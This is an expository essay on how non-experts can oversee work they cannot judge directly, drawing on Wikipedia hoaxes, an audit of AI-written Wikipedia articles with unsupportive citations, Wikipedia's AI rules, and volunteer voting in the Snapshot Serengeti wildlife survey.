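Kumar and colleagues also tested how well ordinary readers can recognise a hoax. They chose 64 hoaxes that had passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They matched these with 64 real articles of similar length and formatting, then made 320 pairs, each with one hoax and one real article. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had to pick the hoax in each pair without searching the web or following links. Ten people judged each pair. To discourage random clicking, the researchers mixed in some obvious pairs and discarded the answers of anyone who got too many of those wrong.

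The workers picked the hoax 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The researchers' program got 86% on the same pairs, but it also had information from outside the two articles, which the workers could not see. When Kumar and colleagues restricted the program to the articles' appearance, its score dropped to 47%, about the same as guessing. The workers did better than this restricted version, presumably because they understood what the articles said.

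The workers tended to suspect the shorter article, and the one with fewer links and less of Wikipedia's usual formatting, although the hoaxes in these pairs tended to be longer. The hoaxes that fooled the most people were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest ones. Only 31% of judgements correctly identified the article on DXMM, a Philippine radio station, as real. It was short and clumsily phrased, and had no links or sections.

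This shows what happens when an overseer judges work by whether it looks professional, without searching the web or opening sources. Length, headings and links show that somebody put effort into an article, but a hoaxer can put in the same effort. Patrollers may search the web and open sources, so this doesn't measure how well they perform.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *HOAXPEDIA*, compared 311 hoaxes with real articles on similar subjects and found that the two also resembled each other in their writing. The median sentence had about 21 words in the real articles and 22 in the hoaxes. A standard readability formula gave 9.4 and 9.5, so both suited readers with about nine years of schooling. In one deletion discussion they quote, an editor admitted, "I wouldn't have questioned it had I come across it organically".

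### Evidence from outside the article

The program that Kumar and colleagues built used three kinds of evidence that a reader of the page would not normally see.

- **The creator's record.** About 3% of ordinary articles came from accounts less than an hour old. For hoaxes that did well, the figure was 25%, and for hoaxes that reviewers caught on patrol it was 60%.
- **Earlier mentions.** Other articles usually mention a real subject before it has its own page. This was true of 60% of real articles and 40% of successful hoaxes. Where a successful hoax did have an earlier mention, in 24% of cases the mention was less than an hour old. Kumar and colleagues suspect that hoaxers often planted these themselves, because anonymous users had added 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, against 19% for real articles.
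- **The surrounding links.** The pages that a real article links to tend to link to one another as well. A hoaxer can easily link to a dozen real pages, but those pages may have little to do with one another.

A non-expert could use this evidence, since none of it requires knowledge of the subject. But it concerns the author and the article's surroundings, and it is sometimes misleading. In 960 cases, editors flagged a real article as a hoax and later cleared it. A quarter of these articles came from accounts less than an hour old, the same share as for successful hoaxes. Treating every new editor as a likely liar would drive away honest newcomers.

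The program's scores also come from tests with equal numbers of hoaxes and real articles. On single articles, it was right 92% of the time. Suppose one article in 1,000 is a hoax and the program is wrong about 8% of articles of each kind. Out of 100,000 articles, it would flag 92 of the 100 hoaxes and 7,992 real articles, so about 1% of its flags would be correct. Someone would still have to check the sources of more than 8,000 flagged articles.

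Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke report that an article's editing timeline separates hoaxes from real articles better than the text does. But the timeline may be less useful for finding hoaxes that nobody suspects yet. Hoaxes had bursts of editing at the start and end of their lives, and the researchers suggest that the last burst comes from the discussion about deleting the page. If so, the timeline partly reflects the fact that somebody has already caught the hoax.

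### The Bicholim conflict

Even a second, more careful inspection can miss invented sources. In July 2007 a user created a long Wikipedia article on the Bicholim conflict, a war in India that never took place. Kolbe (2013) reports in *Hoaxes draw media attention; Sue Gardner's op-ed; Women of Wikipedia* that it became a "good article" that October. Editors give this status after a review, and less than 1% of English articles have it, according to The Daily Dot. Somebody then nominated the page for the higher rank of "featured article". The reviewers rejected it for relying too heavily on a few weak sources, but they didn't notice that the sources did not exist.

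The article kept its status for five years. In December 2012 an editor with the username ShelfSkewed was working through a list of pages with invalid ISBNs, which included this article, and found that none of the books it cited seemed to exist. Editors deleted the article the same day.

The ISBN test is a weak check on any one book, but it works better against someone who makes up several numbers without knowing the rule for the last digit. An invented number has about a one in ten chance of being valid, so three would all pass only about once in 1,000 tries. A hoaxer who knew the rule, or who copied the numbers of real books, would have avoided this list, and somebody would have had to look up the titles to catch the hoax. That takes a few minutes with a library catalogue, but nobody seems to have done it in either review.

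Requiring sources can also lead people to fake them. Kolbe also describes Legolas2186, an editor who wrote close to 100 good articles and several featured ones, including the one on the singer Madonna. Other editors later found that Legolas2186 had often falsified or invented quotations and sources. Kolbe thinks it may be significant that this editor had received several warnings in 2009 for adding unsourced information. If the warnings did prompt the fabrications, the sourcing rule replaced errors that editors could see at once with errors they could find only by checking the sources.

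### The Kashin silver mine

In one of the largest known Wikipedia hoaxes, an editor known as Zhemao wrote 206 articles on invented or heavily embellished Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia and altered many more. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* traces the falsifications to 2010, when she added false stories about Heshen, a real Qing dynasty official. She moved on to Russia in 2012. Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, which reproduces parts of a Vice report, dates the 206 articles to 2019 and later.

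Zhemao said in her apology that she had wanted to learn about history. She could not read scholarly works in English or Russian, so she put sentences together with translation software and made up what was missing. She then wrote more articles to fill the gaps that her earlier inventions had left. Many of them concerned wars between Tver and Moscow, two real medieval states, over a huge but invented silver mine at the real town of Kashin.

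The articles had plenty of footnotes. Some cited obscure Russian books, and one cited a Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's history of Russia that does not exist. Zhemao claimed on her profile to be a diplomat's daughter with a doctorate from Moscow State University, but she had left education after high school. She ran at least four accounts that supported one another, and on one of them she posed as a doctoral student of Russian history at Peking University.

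Under the sourcing rule, an editor with a doctorate has to prove a claim in the same way as anyone else, so none of this should have mattered. Editors trusted her anyway. In early 2022, a veteran editor, John Yip, gave her an award for her work. He later told Vice that she had "single-handedly invented a new way to undermine Wikipedia".

Yifan, a Chinese novelist, discovered the hoax in 2022 while looking for material for a book. He read about the mine and followed the story from article to article. The Russian versions were much shorter or did not exist. A footnote on medieval mining methods cited an academic paper about automated mining in the 21st century. He then asked Russian speakers, who could not find the wars in Russian historical records. He also discovered that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. He published his findings on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer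 site.

Each part of the deception was open to some check, though the costs (estimated roughly here) varied a great deal.

| What Zhemao supplied | What would have exposed it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A modern mining paper as the source for medieval methods | Support check | Minutes, with no knowledge of Russian history |
| A Chinese translation that nobody had published | Existence check in a library catalogue | Minutes for a reader of Chinese |
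| Pages or editions of Russian books that do not exist | Existence check on the exact edition and page | Hours or days, with access to the books and some Russian |
| Invented wars between real states | Comparison with Russian articles, then with the historical record | Minutes for a warning sign, but a specialist's time for a firm answer |
| A doctorate | Confirmation from the university | Little work, but Zhemao would have had to give her real name |
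| Accounts that supported one another | Comparison of the accounts' technical records | Access that few editors have, and a reason to suspect them |

Two of these checks took little effort, and a non-expert could have made either at any time. A reviewer would not have needed to check every footnote. If half of an article's citations are bad, checking five at random will find at least one bad citation 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). If only one in 20 is bad, checking five will find a bad one about 23% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at catching wholesale fabrication but not occasional errors.

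But the sample has to be random. A reviewer who checks sources only "where accessible" will check the easy footnotes and skip the Russian books, so a deceiver can cite those books for the false claims. A better rule would flag a claim as unconfirmed if nobody can open its source. It would also flag many true statements about Russian history, since most Chinese editors can't read the books that support those either.

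Zhemao's articles also had much of the outside evidence that the hoax-detecting program relied on. She had been editing for years, and her articles mentioned and linked to one another. Summarizing their work, Kumar and colleagues wrote that an article's content is easy to fake but its relation to other articles is not. Zhemao faked both, though it took her several million words.

Cleaning up the hoax required more expertise than discovering it. Volunteers went through her contributions to nearly 300 articles, and some wrote to experts for help separating the real history from the invented. Editors deleted most of the articles and kept a few that other people had improved. The mixture of truth and fiction also confused Sixth Tone, which at first assumed that the town of Kashin was fictional and corrected the error after reading a Russian news site's coverage of its report.

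### When a false claim becomes its own source

In all these cases, opening the cited source would have revealed a problem. That doesn't help when the source took the claim from Wikipedia, which is called circular sourcing. A well-known example began as a joke in July 2008, when Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. Wikipedia's *Brazilian aardvark* recounts that he and his brother had seen coatis in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks. Breves wrote in the coati article, without citing a source, that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up.

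The name stayed for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from university presses. When a coati escaped in an English town in February 2013, the *Bucks Free Press* ran the headline "Brazilian aardvark on the loose in Marlow", according to Wiktionary's entry *Brazilian aardvark*. Once a newspaper has printed such a name, a Wikipedia editor can cite the article in good faith. The claim then passes an existence check, because the article is real, and a support check, because the article uses the name. It may well pass a source-quality check too, since local newspapers and university presses have editors and reputations to protect.

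Counting sources makes the problem worse. If hundreds of websites all copied Breves, then on Goldman's account each additional one leaves the odds that the claim is true unchanged. But a reader who treated the sites as independent would become almost certain that a schoolboy's joke was true.

An overseer who knows no zoology can still catch this kind of error by comparing dates. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, so anyone can find the edit that introduced the nickname and then look for a source from before July 2008. If there is none, the overseer should flag the claim as unconfirmed. But the search is slow, and a sentence that cites a respectable newspaper gives readers no reason to start it. The search is also harder when a claim started somewhere without a public record of changes, since newspapers and books often don't say where they found a small detail.

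By the time the truth came out, enough people had used the nickname that a dictionary could quote them, so in a sense coatis were "also known as" Brazilian aardvarks. Wikipedia's editors removed the name only after *The New Yorker* published the story in May 2014, with Breves's account of the joke.

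## AI-written Wikipedia text with real but unsupportive sources

Zhemao spent years inventing Russian history and footnotes to support it. A student can now get a Wikipedia article with footnotes from a chatbot in minutes and believe that the sources support it. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, has had to deal with many such articles. According to its January 2026 report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, it brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. The report describes what happened when staff checked those editors' work.

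### The audit

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, staff spot-checked new editors' work, mainly to check that the cited sources existed. In the first half of 2025 they noticed more text with typical chatbot formatting, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, then used Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human or AI-written, to check all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, or about 6%, none of which dated from before ChatGPT. About half of the staff spent a month that summer checking the flagged articles against their sources.

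Invented sources, the expected problem, appeared in only 7% of the flagged articles (about 12). More than two-thirds (at least 119) failed verification, typically because a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed this way.

An existence check would therefore have exposed about 12 articles, while a support check exposed at least 119. The earlier spot checks were mostly existence checks, which helps explain why the problem had gone unnoticed. Reading the articles without opening the sources didn't help much either, since most of the edits staff later removed had looked acceptable on a cursory review. Ross said at a panel in September 2026 that editors have traditionally judged contributors by whether their writing is coherent and shows familiarity with the subject. He thinks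 AI text has made those signals unreliable, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026).

The audit is good evidence that non-experts can check whether sources support claims. The articles covered whatever subjects the participants were studying, so the staff can't have been specialists in all of them. But the staff couldn't tell which of the unsupported claims were false. Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when connecting a particular claim to a particular source. This is probably because the chatbot writes a sentence from its general knowledge and then attaches a source on the same topic, as some human editors do. If so, many of the unsupported sentences were true, and the number of failed checks is a poor guide to the number of false claims.

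### Limits of the audit

Wiki Education counted articles rather than claims, so the two-thirds figure depends on how many bad sentences an article needed to fail. Suppose a careful human writer gets 5% of citations wrong, at random. An article with 20 cited sentences would have a 64% chance of at least one bad citation (1 − 0.95²⁰). If one were enough to fail an article, almost two-thirds of this writer's articles would fail too. The statement that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is much stronger evidence against the AI-written articles, although it is a summary rather than a count.

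Staff also had no matched set of human-written articles for comparison. Walden and colleagues found that 26.5% of claims in biographies were unsupported, which suggests that human editors make the same mistake. That figure is well short of "nearly every" sentence, though it comes from a different method. The staff knew that Pangram had flagged every article they read, which may have made them stricter. A better test would mix flagged and unflagged articles from the same courses, hide Pangram's results from the checkers and count individual claims.

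Another problem is that the audit covered only text that Pangram had flagged. A student who used a chatbot, checked every claim and rewrote the text would be less likely to be flagged than one who pasted the output unread, so the audit probably overstates how badly AI-assisted writing does in general. False alarms seem less of a concern, at least for ordinary prose. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, working with Ross, used Pangram to test student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's launch, and it classified all of them as human. It did make mistakes on bibliographies and outlines. Wiki Education gets the service as a donation, so it isn't a neutral judge of Pangram, but other people could check these results.

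The audited text came from chatbots of late 2022 to mid-2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. There is less evidence on newer ones. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, told the September 2026 panel that he could always find some way his students' flagged text failed verification. That requires only one failure per text, though, and Pangram had again chosen the texts.

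### Making the author find the passage

In autumn 2025 Wiki Education began running participants' edits through Pangram almost as soon as they made them, including edits to drafts. At first, removed text could return if the course instructor, acting as a subject expert, confirmed that it was accurate and found each fact in the cited source. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), published about six months after the report on the audit, describes a procedure that puts the work on the author:

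1. Pangram flags a piece of text, and the author gets an automatic email.
2. Staff remove the text if it is in a live article.
3. The author confirms each claim by quoting the paragraph of the source that it summarises.
4. If the author can do this, the text may go back. If not, staff ask the author to keep it out.

Requiring the author to supply the supporting passage saves the checker a lot of time, because checking a source takes longest when it doesn't support the claim. A checker who finds the passage can stop there, but one who doesn't has to keep reading to be sure it isn't there. Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1894 and cites a 300-page county history. If the author took the date from the book, finding the paragraph again is easy. If a chatbot supplied both the date and the citation, the author has to do the search that staff would otherwise have done. Once the author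 provides the paragraph, anyone can compare it with the article's sentence in a minute.

The quotation needs checking too. Legolas2186 invented quotations by hand, and a chatbot can do so on request. Searching an online source for the exact words takes seconds, but a printed book is still inconvenient to check. A quoted paragraph may also mislead if the source later qualifies it. Even an accurate quotation can't show that the source is right or that the article includes everything important. An instructor who knew the subject might have noticed such errors or omissions.

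The share of participants' content that Pangram flags peaked in spring 2025 and had fallen to just above 10% by the first half of 2026. Most flags are on drafts and exercises. Of the 6,357 new editors in autumn 2025, 5% triggered an alert in a live article, whereas Wiki Education had expected about 25%. That expectation was extrapolated from the earlier trend, and the effort also included training, warning emails and removals, so it's unclear how much the quoting requirement contributed.

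Fewer flags don't necessarily mean better citations. Some students may have learned to disguise AI text, for instance by rewriting it with "humanizer" programs, and Wiki Education says it has no good way of measuring what Pangram misses. Checking whether the sources support the text in a random sample of unflagged articles would settle the question, but it would require much more reading.

Wiki Education is also training newcomers to check whether cited sources support the text. In a new exercise, each participant picks an article to which a past participant added flagged text, reads the cited source and tries to find the information there. In a revised peer-review exercise, participants do the same with one another's work. The exercises teach more people to check citations and should also discourage careless use of chatbots.

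### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

English Wikipedia went further than asking for quotations. On 20 March 2026, its editors accepted a ban on using large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to write articles, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch.

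Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. First, editors may ask a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing and adopt some after reviewing them, as long as the model adds no content. A later wording, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), narrowed "refinements" to "basic copyedits". Second, editors may use a model to translate articles from other language editions. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation requires them to check the original article's sources and to know both languages well enough to confirm the translation, so this exception relies on a form of expertise as well as a procedure.

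The ban is hard to enforce because AI text is difficult to recognise. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like chatbots and that editors need more than stylistic signs to justify sanctions. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models identified AI-written articles about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did little better than chance. The guide concludes that a skilled editor who tags ten pages has probably accused one person falsely.

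This is too optimistic if most pages are human-written. Brooks et al. (2024) found that detectors flagged just over 5% of newly created English articles. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written and that a skilled editor misjudges 10% of each kind. The editor will tag 45 AI-written articles and 95 human-written ones, so about two-thirds of the tags will be wrong. Checking a few citations before tagging an article would reduce these errors, and it doesn't require skill at recognizing chatbot prose.

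Editors based another rule on checking whether sources support the text. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that the editor Ilyas Lebleu checked a citation in a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, and found that the cited page didn't mention them. Lebleu then spot-checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced additions. Under the resulting rule, an OKA translator who receives four correct warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if another example is found. Editors may then delete the translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it.

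The rule treats failed checks as a track record, the evidence Goldman thought most useful to a novice. But it counts failures without considering how many articles editors have checked. A translator who publishes ten articles a week produces 260 in six months. If editors check one in 20, they will look at 13, and five of those (38%) would have to fail before the translator is blocked. If editors checked more, a much more careful translator could reach the same limit.

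OKA said in a job advertisement that it expected 5 to 20 articles from a week of up to 40 hours, or two to eight hours per article, including any checking. Its president, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that there is no fixed quota and that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent. OKA has added a review by a second language model, which he describes as a complement to human checking. The second model may catch many slips, but both models can make the same error, and comparing the text with the original article won't reveal that the original misreported its source.

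### When checking costs more than writing

Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. Chatbots have removed most of that effort. Wiki Education spent "far more" time cleaning up the flagged articles than editors had probably spent creating them. It also concluded that its staff would need much longer to check AI-generated articles than to research and write the articles themselves. In that case, an overseer who needs a reliable article is better off writing it than checking an AI draft.

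Pangram made the audit feasible by reducing the number of articles the staff had to read. At the same pace, reading all 3,078 articles would have occupied half of the staff for about 17 months. But 2,900 articles went unread, and the number of bad citations in them is unknown.

If checkers pick work at random, the share of all false claims they catch is the share of the work they check multiplied by their catch rate on it. In the earlier worked example, existence and support checks together found 70% of the false claims. Checkers with time for only half of the text would find 35%. If output then grew tenfold while their hours stayed the same, they would find 3.5%, even though the procedure worked as well as before on the text they checked. Bodkin and colleagues expect this shortage of attention to arrive before the shortage of knowledge.

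Wikipedia has responded by letting editors remove some text without checking it. In August 2025 it adopted a faster way to delete certain AI-written articles, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that editors must be able to delete bogus content as quickly as others can generate it. Wikipedia's later guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content extends this to a person's past edits. Once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI, they may undo that person's similar edits without reviewing each one. The person must also have been blocked, become inactive or agreed to the clean-up, or other editors must have reached a consensus for it. Anyone may restore the text, but only after closely reviewing all of it and its sources.

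This turns Magnus's association effect into a rule and takes little effort per edit, but it also removes an unknown number of true and properly sourced statements. An encyclopedia can usually do without a paragraph until somebody rewrites it, but a department that needs a report by a deadline can't discard the work as easily. It can, however, require the supplier to provide the supporting passages before it accepts anything.

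Making authors find the passages also limits how much they submit, because searching takes time. That limit may not hold for AI agents, which can edit without a person directing each step. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited others. Lebleu told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". An agent could attach a quotation to every sentence almost as easily as it writes the sentence. The quotations would still shorten each check, and software could confirm that each one appears in its source if the source is available as text. But if a person has to decide whether each passage supports its sentence, that person's work grows with the agent's output.

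## Snapshot Serengeti: agreement among untrained volunteers

People who are not zoologists have no cited source to check when they identify an antelope in a blurred photograph, but they can compare their answers with one another's. Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife survey in Tanzania, has used this check on hundreds of thousands of photographs. Experts have also identified the animals in several thousand of them, so we can measure which errors agreement among non-experts catches and which it misses.

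The survey uses camera traps, which take pictures automatically when something warm moves in front of them. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes 225 of these cameras, spread over 1,125 square kilometres of Serengeti National Park. Between 2010 and 2013 they produced 1.2 million image sets, each a burst of one to three photographs taken within about a second. Heat or moving vegetation had triggered most of these sets, but about 323,000 showed animals. More than 28,000 registered and about 40,000 unregistered volunteers identified the animals on a public website.

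### From votes to an answer

The volunteers had a short tutorial, but nobody trained or tested them. For each picture (counting an image set as one picture), they chose from a menu of 48 animals and groups of animals, or pressed a button marked "nothing here". Beginners could narrow the menu by features such as the shape of the horns or tail. The website kept showing a picture to new people until one of four things had happened:

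- the first five people had all answered "nothing here";
- ten people in total had answered "nothing here";
- ten people had named the same species;
- people had named a species 25 times, whether or not they agreed.

Volunteers worked faster than the cameras, so many pictures went round again, and a typical picture of an animal ended up with 27 answers.

A program then chose the answer with the most votes, even if it fell short of a majority, a method called plurality voting. If 7 of 15 people say wildebeest, 5 say buffalo and 3 say topi (an antelope), the answer is wildebeest. The method works well when the wrong answers are scattered. In one real case, 10 of 14 volunteers recognised a spotted hyena, while two said warthog, one said jackal and one said wildcat.

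### How often the vote was right

In *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) compared the volunteers' winning answers with expert identifications of 3,829 randomly chosen pictures. They matched on 3,750 (97.9%). Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time, and individual experts matched the final expert verdict 96.6% of the time. Experts get tired after hundreds of photographs and sometimes click on the wrong animal.

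The volunteers' lead over a single expert is narrow and may depend on which pictures are used. On a larger set of 4,149 pictures, some showing more than one species, the volunteers scored 96.6%. The researchers' method of settling the right answers also hides some mistakes. Usually only one expert looked at a picture. Two of the researchers made the final decision if that expert disagreed with the volunteers or found the picture especially difficult. If the expert and the volunteers made the same mistake, their answer would normally have counted as correct.

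The overall accuracy mostly reflects how well volunteers identified common animals. Wildebeest appeared in 1,740 of the 4,149 pictures and zebras in 888, and the volunteers got more than 99% of each right. Their accuracy was only 70% for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, which are small, insect-eating relatives of the hyena. Volunteers reported aardwolves in 162 of the 323,000 animal pictures, so getting all of those wrong would lower the overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

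The figures for rare animals are also rough, because the set of 4,149 contained only three pictures of jackals and two of aardwolves. Swanson and colleagues later added about 1,700 expert-checked pictures, many of rare species, but they chose these based on the volunteers' answers, so a rare animal that the volunteers had mistaken for a common one was unlikely to be included.

### Measuring disagreement

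The project also calculates how much the volunteers disagreed about each picture, using a measure called evenness:

evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_S ln p_S) ÷ ln S

Here S is the number of species volunteers named, and each p is the share of votes for one of them. "Nothing here" answers do not count. Evenness is defined as 0 if everyone agrees, and it is 1 if the votes are split equally.

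For the votes of 7, 5 and 3, the shares are 0.467, 0.333 and 0.2. The sum in brackets is −1.044, and ln 3 is 1.099, so evenness is 1.044 ÷ 1.099, or about 0.95. For votes of 14 and 1, evenness is 0.245 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.35.

| Votes | Evenness |
|---|---|
| 15 for one species | 0 |
| 14 and 1 | 0.35 |
| 13 and 2 | 0.57 |
| 10, 2, 1 and 1 (the spotted hyena) | 0.65 |
| 7, 5 and 3 | 0.95 |

The winning answer was right for 99.8% of pictures with evenness below 0.5, but for only 85% of those above 0.5 and 71% of those above 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 is strict, since two dissenters out of 15 are enough to exceed it, and the winning answer was right for many of the pictures above it, including the hyena.

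This lets the project decide with little effort which pictures to send to its experts. The percentages appear to describe the enlarged set of 5,558 pictures, in which 277 answers were wrong or the animal was impossible to identify. If so, an expert could find about 97% of the known errors by checking only the pictures with evenness above 0.5, which were about 1,800, or a third of the set. Bird-recording projects such as eBird instead ask experts to review unusual sightings. Swanson and colleagues point out that this misses rare animals reported as common ones.

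### Why five volunteers did worse than expected

Suppose that five volunteers each have an 85% chance of being right about any picture, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² ≈ 0.97

Plurality voting should do even better, because the right answer can win with only two of five votes if the other three are all different. But when Swanson and colleagues repeatedly drew five votes at random from those cast on each picture, the winning answer was right only about 90% of the time. With ten votes it was right about 95% of the time, compared with at least 99% expected if the votes were independent. Accuracy levelled off near 98% after 20 votes.

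Part of the reason is that some pictures are much harder than others. Suppose that 80% of pictures are easy and each volunteer is right on 93.75% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each volunteer is right on half of them. The average is still 85%. A majority of five will be right on 99.8% of the easy pictures but only 50% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. These numbers are invented to fit the observed figure, but they show that uneven difficulty could explain the whole gap, even if volunteers looking at the same picture err independently.

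Shared errors could also explain it, and they are harder to deal with. When a picture is blurred, the guesses tend to scatter, so evenness is high and the picture goes to an expert. But suppose that 60% of volunteers mistake a particular aardwolf for a striped hyena and the other 40% get it right. A majority of five will say striped hyena 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will say so 85% of the time. More votes help only if the right answer is the most popular one; otherwise they make the mistake more likely. And if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, evenness is low, so the picture doesn't appear to need an expert.

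### Rare animals

Accuracy improved with up to about ten votes and then changed little for jackals, aardwolves and topi, which volunteers often failed to recognise. Accuracy was still low after 30 votes for civets, genets and striped hyenas, which volunteers often reported by mistake. Swanson and colleagues suggest that volunteers have few chances to learn what rare animals look like and are especially eager to report them.

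Rare animals also lead to false alarms for the same reason that rare hoaxes did. If the cameras photograph 5,300 spotted hyenas and 60 striped ones, mislabelling 1% of the spotted ones as striped produces 53 false striped hyenas, almost as many as the real ones.

A later study of the same project found a clear case of shared error. Huebner, Palmer and Packer (2024), in *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*, tested a system in which an image-recognition model labels each picture and volunteers then vote on the label. The model alone misidentified 37% of aardwolves. After the volunteers voted, the error rate rose to 45%, because so many chose "striped hyena". The researchers suspect that people were hoping to see one. Many of the pictures were also taken at night without a view of the tail, which even experts find difficult.

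In this system, for most species, the research team looks at a picture if no answer has more than half the vote after 15 votes. The team never sees a picture that a majority has misidentified. Huebner and colleagues therefore advise researchers to review species that people are known to confuse, even where the volunteers agree. But somebody has to know which species those are, and they won't learn it from the votes.

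### The missing "I don't know" button

The menu had no option for "I don't know". A small prototype had included one, but the undergraduates who tested it chose that option too often, and the answer gave no information about the species. Kosmala (2012), in *we need an i dont know button*, explained to volunteers who wanted the option that even guesses can be useful. If people's guesses about a blur are all small animals, for example, the researchers at least know that it is not one of the large predators they may be studying.

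This is evidence against a simple version of the unconfirmed flag, in which people can mark any item as uncertain. They may do so to avoid effort, and the flag is then a poor guide to which items are really doubtful. Snapshot Serengeti got a more useful flag by making everyone guess and calculating how much their answers disagreed.

The decision also led to errors, though. Experts could not identify the animal in 29 of the 3,829 test pictures, but the program still named a species for each one, and those 29 pictures made up over a third of the 79 errors. In the larger set, no number of volunteers could have correctly identified one other picture, because it showed a duiker, a small antelope that was not an option on the menu.

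Volunteers partly made up for the missing button by pressing "nothing here" when they could see an animal but not identify it. The share of people who did this was the best predictor of whether a picture was impossible to identify. But a picture left circulation if its first five viewers all pressed "nothing here", so some hard-to-see animals may have been lost. The researchers chose the test pictures from those thought to contain animals, so the 97.9% probably doesn't count such losses.

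Other projects have let volunteers give less specific answers. In a Spanish survey described in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025), volunteers could choose "unrecognisable", or name a family when they couldn't tell the species, such as "cervid" for a deer that might be red or fallow. When volunteers named an animal, they were usually right, and more often than either of two AI classifiers, though they missed more of the badgers. The study didn't compare versions with and without the extra options, so we can't tell from it whether they helped.

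### What the experts supplied

Volunteers didn't need to know zoology, but experts had already done much of the work. They placed the cameras on a regular grid, listed the animals that might appear, and chose the features that beginners could use to tell them apart. A volunteer then had to match a picture to one of 48 options, which is much easier than naming an animal without a list. Experts also identified the animals in the test pictures. Without those identifications, the researchers could have calculated evenness but would not have known that 0.5 was a useful cut-off.

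Brown and Williams (2018), in *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information*, argue that ecological projects get reliable data from good design, trained volunteers and professional oversight, and that projects with little training and no sampling plan are better suited to education or exploration. Snapshot Serengeti suggests that training matters less than they imply if many people can look at the same photograph, but it supports their view of design and oversight. An overseer with an AI-written report usually lacks both a complete menu of possible answers and a set of similar reports that experts have already marked.

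### Adding image-recognition models

The cameras eventually produced images faster than the volunteers could label them. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that a researcher is now using Google's SpeciesNet model to analyse about 11 million Snapshot Serengeti images in days. In Google's tests on pictures from other projects, SpeciesNet named a species for 83% of animals, and 94.5% of those names were correct. Such models have much the same weakness as the volunteers. *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (Washington State Magazine, 2026) reports that ecologists can rely on AI labels for standard analyses of many common species, but that very rare and easily confused species are still a problem.

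Combining a model with volunteers can correct many mistakes that either would make alone. In Huebner and colleagues' study, volunteers reduced the overall error rate from 35% to 9% on a test set that deliberately included many rare animals. The model was trained on only four caracals (medium-sized wild cats) and misidentified 83% of the test pictures of them, often as lions. Adding the volunteers' votes reduced that error rate to 3%. People can compare an unfamiliar animal with a few reference photographs and notice its ears, whereas this model needed many examples.

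A British project shows how useful agreement between two poor checkers can be. For *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data* (2025), Sharpe, Hill and colleagues put touchscreens in a Newcastle museum and let passing visitors identify animals. The visitors' most common answer was right 71% of the time, and an AI model was right 78%. Where the two agreed, they were right 98% of the time, presumably because they tended to make different mistakes. But they agreed on only 1,713 of 4,849 image sequences, which were probably the easier ones, and someone else would have to identify the other 65%.

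This works only if the model and the people make different mistakes, which is doubtful when the model learned from the people. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) trained models on volunteers' answers from a similar project in Kenya. Volunteers there tended to mistake the rarer Grévy's zebra for the common plains zebra, but not the reverse. Models trained on all the available pictures, most of which showed common species, did the same. A volunteer and one of these models could therefore agree that a Grévy's zebra was a plains zebra, and a project that relied on their agreement would miss the error.

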